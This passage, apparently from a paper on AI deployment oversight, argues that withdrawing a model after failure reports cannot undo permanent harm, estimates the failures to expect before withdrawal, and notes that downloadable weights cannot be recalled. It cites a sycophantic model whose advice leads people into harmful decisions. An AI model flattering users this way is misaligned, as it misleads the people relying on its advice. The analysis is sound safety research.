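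Rollback also cannot undo permanent harm, such as the effects of a decision somebody made on the sycophantic model's advice. For such harm, developers have to be able to accept, in advance, the number of failures before withdrawal, which is k/q plus those that occur while staff respond. If even one failure is unacceptable, developers cannot rely on reports and need either a design that prevents the harm or enough evidence of safety before the first use. The same applies to models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies.
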